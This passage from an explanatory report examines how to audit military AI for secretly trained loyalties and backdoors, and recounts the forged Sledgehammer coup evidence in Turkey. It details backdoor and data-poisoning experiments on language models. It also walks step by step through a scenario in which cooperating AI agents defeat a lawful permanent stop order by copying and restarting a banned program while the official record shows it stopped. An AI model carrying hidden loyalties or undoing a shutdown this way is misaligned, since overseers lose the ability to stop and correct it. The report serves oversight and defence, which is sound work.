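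Such a search could also accuse the wrong person. An automated auditor that knew both the name and the trigger got loyal behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40 percent of runs, but the same model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent without any loyalty training. Lamerton and Roger therefore repeated one test on their middle-sized model with four other politicians' names, which gave them a baseline for comparison. The politician the model was trained to favour scored 18 percent, and the others scored between 4 and 8 percent.

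Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random conversations from each data set and rated how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned set. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating did, which would still give an investigator a lead. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write poisoned data that looks harmless.

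A newer method uses training itself as a test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small part of its parameters change. A model that already hides the behaviour should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this with the ratio

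R = score after limited training ÷ score after full training

where the score is how strongly the model displays the behaviour. In one test they used an open model that sometimes pretends to have run computer code. With 5 percent of the parameters free to change, R was 0.64 for that behaviour and zero for two behaviours that the model was not known to hide.

The auditor needs to suspect the right behaviour but doesn't have to know what triggers it. The method also distinguished seven of the AuditBench behaviours from an ordinary model, but not the preference for Russia. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

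| Access | What auditors can do with it | Who could refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Try names and triggers | The ministry, if the military version is secret |
| Training data | Look for poisoned examples | The developer, or a ministry that supplied the data |
| Weights | Examine the model's internal activity | The developer or the ministry |
| Permission to train a copy | Measure how easily it learns a suspected behaviour | The developer or the ministry |

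All these experiments used language models much smaller than the leading ones, and none involved a weapon. They support only the modest conclusion that an audit limited to questions and answers can't clear a military system. Auditors who find a hidden behaviour may also be unable to remove it. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which simple attempts to train away a planted trigger failed.

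The choice of auditor matters as much as the method. Dillingham and colleagues point out that every American institution now placed to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, which has good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign power or an AI company but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president. They want Congress to set up its own technical team. That team would also need software that no one has tampered with. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in an AI safety filter, so a faction that could reach the auditors' software might make it overlook a model loyal to the faction.

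### Questions that separate the cases

An audit may find nothing, so investigators also have to examine the arrangements around a force. They can tell most lawful programmes from a faction's by asking five questions.

| Question | What a lawful programme can usually show | What should worry an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order the force to act? | A chain of command with several named people | One official, or orders that bypass the general staff |
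| Who can stop it? | Someone the commander can't dismiss, with a method that has worked in an exercise | Only the person who gives the orders |
| Who was told? | Cleared legislators, auditors and military lawyers | Only the official's own appointees |
| Which law authorises it? | A statute, budget line or signed order older than the purchase | A spoken approval, or paperwork from after the discovery |
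| Who built the software, and who checked it? | Separate organisations | One supplier that did both |

Bad answers about who was told of a force and which law authorised it do not prove that a faction exists. Switzerland's P-26 would have done badly on both questions, but nobody has shown that it planned to seize power. The legal question may also never be settled. In Ireland, historians still argue over whether a minister had authorised the 1970 arms purchase.

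Vacant posts can leave a legislator with nobody to summon, though vacancies are common after a reorganisation. In November 2026, the Pentagon would not confirm who ran its Maven software. An anonymous source told Vincent that the colonel in charge had left and that several other senior jobs were empty.

The question about stopping the force is probably the most useful, because it can be tested in practice. During an exercise, an official outside the chain of command could send a stop order while observers count how many drones land. A lawful commander has little reason to refuse the test. A pass would not rule out a secret loyalty, since a disloyal system might behave well until the real attempt, but a failure would be a fact that the ministry had to explain.

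Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. If three officials each commanded a third of a drone force and used different suppliers, a plotter among them would have to win over or deceive the other two, much as he would with human regiments. This doesn't work if the plotter is a superior all three answer to, as he was for South Korea's commanders in 2024.

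### How AI agents could undo a lawful stop

A legal right to stop a force is of little use if the software that runs it can start it again. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, show how this could happen even if no AI system breaks a rule. They imagine a military computing network run by five AI agents, each with a narrow job:

- A planning agent can mark programs as critical.
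- A scheduling agent can also mark programs as critical, and can make standby copies of them.
- A cyber-defence agent can flag users who are missing from the approved command list.
- An identity agent can log out flagged users and extend emergency roles.
- A continuity agent restarts critical programs that have stopped.

The government has just ordered a permanent stop to a dangerous autonomous program. One way for the agents to defeat the order takes three steps:

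1. The scheduling agent marks the program as critical, which emergency rules allow it to do on its own authority.
2. It makes a standby copy. The stop order covers only copies that existed when the government issued it, so it does not apply to the new one.
3. The continuity agent finds a critical program that isn't running and starts the copy.

The official record still displays the stop as in force, so ministers would think the program was off.

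Another route looks more like a coup. The planning agent marks the program as critical. The cyber-defence agent finds that the official who ordered the program stopped is not on the command list, and flags him. Under the network's rules, the flag cancels his order, and the continuity agent restarts the program. A faction that controlled the list could cause this by deleting his name.

Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents. Eight groups contain both the scheduling and continuity agents, which is enough for the copying route. Two more lack the scheduling agent but contain the planning, cyber-defence and continuity agents, which is enough for the other route. So 10 of the 31 groups can defeat the stop, but no agent can do it alone from the normal starting state. An inspector who tested the agents one at a time from that state would pass all five.

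The same problem affects the officials who grant emergency powers. The network has four such powers, each with a respectable purpose and each approved by a different office. No single power makes the stop fail, but 7 of the 16 combinations do. A faction could therefore get the powers it needed from several honest offices, none of which would see the full combination.

### What makes a path independent

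Sahoo and Shenk's remedy depends on an independent path, a route for orders that the agents cannot block, alter, impersonate or revoke. For each failure that planners consider possible, such as a power cut or missing staff, at least one path must still work, and the agents must have no control over anything that path relies on. An emergency line to the defence minister isn't independent if he has to log in through an identity system that the agents manage. Planners may rely on different paths for different failures, but if two failures could happen together, at least one path must survive both.

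In the model, officials with their own sensors and login can see the problem and halt the program a second time, but the continuity agent can start it again. To stop the program for good, officials must block the restart, either by recording the halt somewhere the agents can't write or by removing the continuity agent's power to restart programs no later than the moment of the halt.

Both remedies have drawbacks. If the stop register goes offline during an attack, a system that blocks restarts by default will also block programs that the army needs, while one that allows them by default would restart the forbidden program too.

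Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented network. They wrote no code and ran no experiment, and their agents follow fixed rules without learning or conspiring. The figure of 10 in 31 therefore describes their design and does not measure how often real systems would fail. Widely used software does restart programs to match a declared plan, so that part of the design is realistic, but the rule that a flag cancels a stop order is their own assumption.

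They also assume the stop is lawful. If a faction held the office that issues stops, a stop order that always worked would let it switch off the units that might resist. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that such safeguards could help an incumbent hold on to power. A country might therefore want two people from different branches of government to approve a permanent stop, though the delay could be dangerous if the drones were already moving.

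### The Sledgehammer case

An investigator can also make the opposite mistake of taking innocent officers for a faction. In January 2010 the Turkish newspaper Taraf published what it said were the army's plans for a 2003 coup, code-named Sledgehammer. The plans called for bombing a mosque in Istanbul, arranging the loss of a Turkish jet and arresting politicians and journalists. An unidentified person had given a Taraf reporter a suitcase of 6,000 military documents, according to Al-Monitor (2014).

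The story was easy to believe because Turkey's army had removed governments before, and the alleged leader, General Çetin Doğan, had played a prominent part in forcing out an Islamist-led government in 1997. The suitcase also contained real recordings of a seminar he had held in March 2003, where officers discussed how they would respond to an imaginary Islamist uprising.

Prosecutors charged 365 officers, and in September 2012 a court convicted about 330 of them. *The Plot Against the Generals* (Rodrik, 2014) gives the number of acquittals as 34, while JURIST's *Turkish court sentences former military officers for coup plot* (2012) gives it as 36. Doğan and other senior officers received 20 years. An appeals court upheld 237 of the sentences in October 2013.

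Dani Rodrik, an economist then at Harvard, is Doğan's son-in-law. He and his wife, Pınar Doğan, spent four years arguing that the documents were forgeries. He was not neutral, but others could check much of his evidence.

The central plan was a Word file dated December 2002, on a CD apparently made in March 2003. The file's raw data referred to Calibri, a font that Microsoft first released to the public in 2006 and made the default in Office 2007. The forgers had saved the file in an older format, but the newer program left traces that an ordinary reader would not see. Another file listed a drug company under a name it took only after a takeover in 2008.

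In late 2010 prosecutors found a matching CD and a hard drive under the floor of a naval base, which seemed to prove that the plans came from the military. But forensic analysis showed that somebody had used a computer with its clock set back to copy the incriminating files onto the drive after July 2009, when the navy last used it.

### How the official checks failed

The court had plenty of expert opinion. Police investigators treated the documents as genuine, and three specialists from TÜBİTAK, the state scientific research body, appeared to authenticate the CDs. Rodrik alleges that the police distorted their reports and that prosecutors withheld letters that exposed further errors. He also says that the government replaced the presiding judge two days before the trial, and that the court repeatedly refused to appoint its own experts to look for tampering. When the defence produced American,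 German and Turkish reports on the Office 2007 traces, the judges answered that opening an old file in a newer program would explain the traces. The judges were wrong, because the experts had examined the files as they were on the original CDs.

In June 2014 Turkey's constitutional court ruled unanimously that the officers had not had a fair trial, and the prisoners were freed. At the retrial, an expert reported that a machine had produced the supposed handwriting on two CDs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Key evidence in Turkey’s Balyoz coup case fabricated*. In spring 2015 the court acquitted 236 officers after the prosecutor said that key evidence was inadmissible, VOA reported. A week later it acquitted another 62, according to JURIST's *Turkish court acquits 62 officers jailed for 2003 coup plot* (2015). In its detailed ruling, the court called the evidence fake, according to the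 headline of Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Turkey’s landmark coup case was fake*.

An appeals court later overturned seven of the acquittals, including Doğan's, according to Turkish Minute. It relied on voice recordings that it said showed the men agreeing to set up a national government and detain politicians. Rodrik maintains that such remarks at the seminar concerned only the imaginary uprising, though he concedes that some of the discussion was improper for officers in a democracy. Proving that documents were forged therefore does not rule out real misconduct by the people they implicate.

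Rodrik blames followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Turkish cleric who lived in Pennsylvania, and alleges that they worked together inside the police, the courts and the press. He cites a soldier who confessed in 2009 to planting forged files on an air base's computers for Gülen's movement. The military prosecutor who took up the case was himself jailed on a charge of extracting the confession by hypnosis. In a 2009 cable, the US embassy called the claim that Gülen's followers controlled the national police "impossible to confirm", but said it had found nobody who disputed it.

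The circumstantial case is serious, but it does not establish who made the CDs or what Gülen knew. Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had supported the prosecution when it weakened the army, and his circle began to speak of fabricated evidence after he fell out with the movement. His government's later accusations therefore need checking too. If Rodrik is right, the faction was among the accusers and used an invented plot to remove its rivals from the army.

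### Evidence from a service that may be captured

This case suggests that evidence from a possibly captured service needs at least one check that the service cannot influence. The Sledgehammer evidence may not have had one, although it seemed to have several. A newspaper had the CDs, investigators found copies at a naval base, and a scientific institute examined them. But anyone able to smuggle real documents out of a military headquarters could probably smuggle forged ones into a base, and the institute belonged to the state.

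The useful checks came from elsewhere. Pınar Doğan, working from an office in the United States, found dozens of errors in the documents with an ordinary search engine, because the forgers could not change a drug company's history. Some defendants had records proving they were travelling when the documents placed them at work. Specialists abroad could examine copies of the disks without needing anything more from the Turkish police.

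The US embassy in Ankara had applied the rule years earlier. Eric Edelman, a former ambassador there, told Rodrik that in 2005 a well-known person connected to the Gülen movement had given him a document and said it was a leaked coup plan. The embassy analysed the document and concluded that it was a forgery.

Forgers with modern AI would make fewer mistakes because they could have software search every page for a font or company name that did not exist at the document's supposed date. Outside watchers should therefore rely less on spotting errors and more on evidence that can't be faked in a document. If a plan lists 2,000 drones, for example, a foreign inspector could ask to count them.

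A faction could also plant false evidence in a rival's weapons. If it secretly trained a rival general's drones to favour him, auditors might correctly detect the loyalty but wrongly blame him for it, because their test shows whom a model favours but not who trained it. To find out who did, investigators would need the supplier's training records and an early copy of the model, preferably one that a foreign laboratory had kept since before anyone accused the general.
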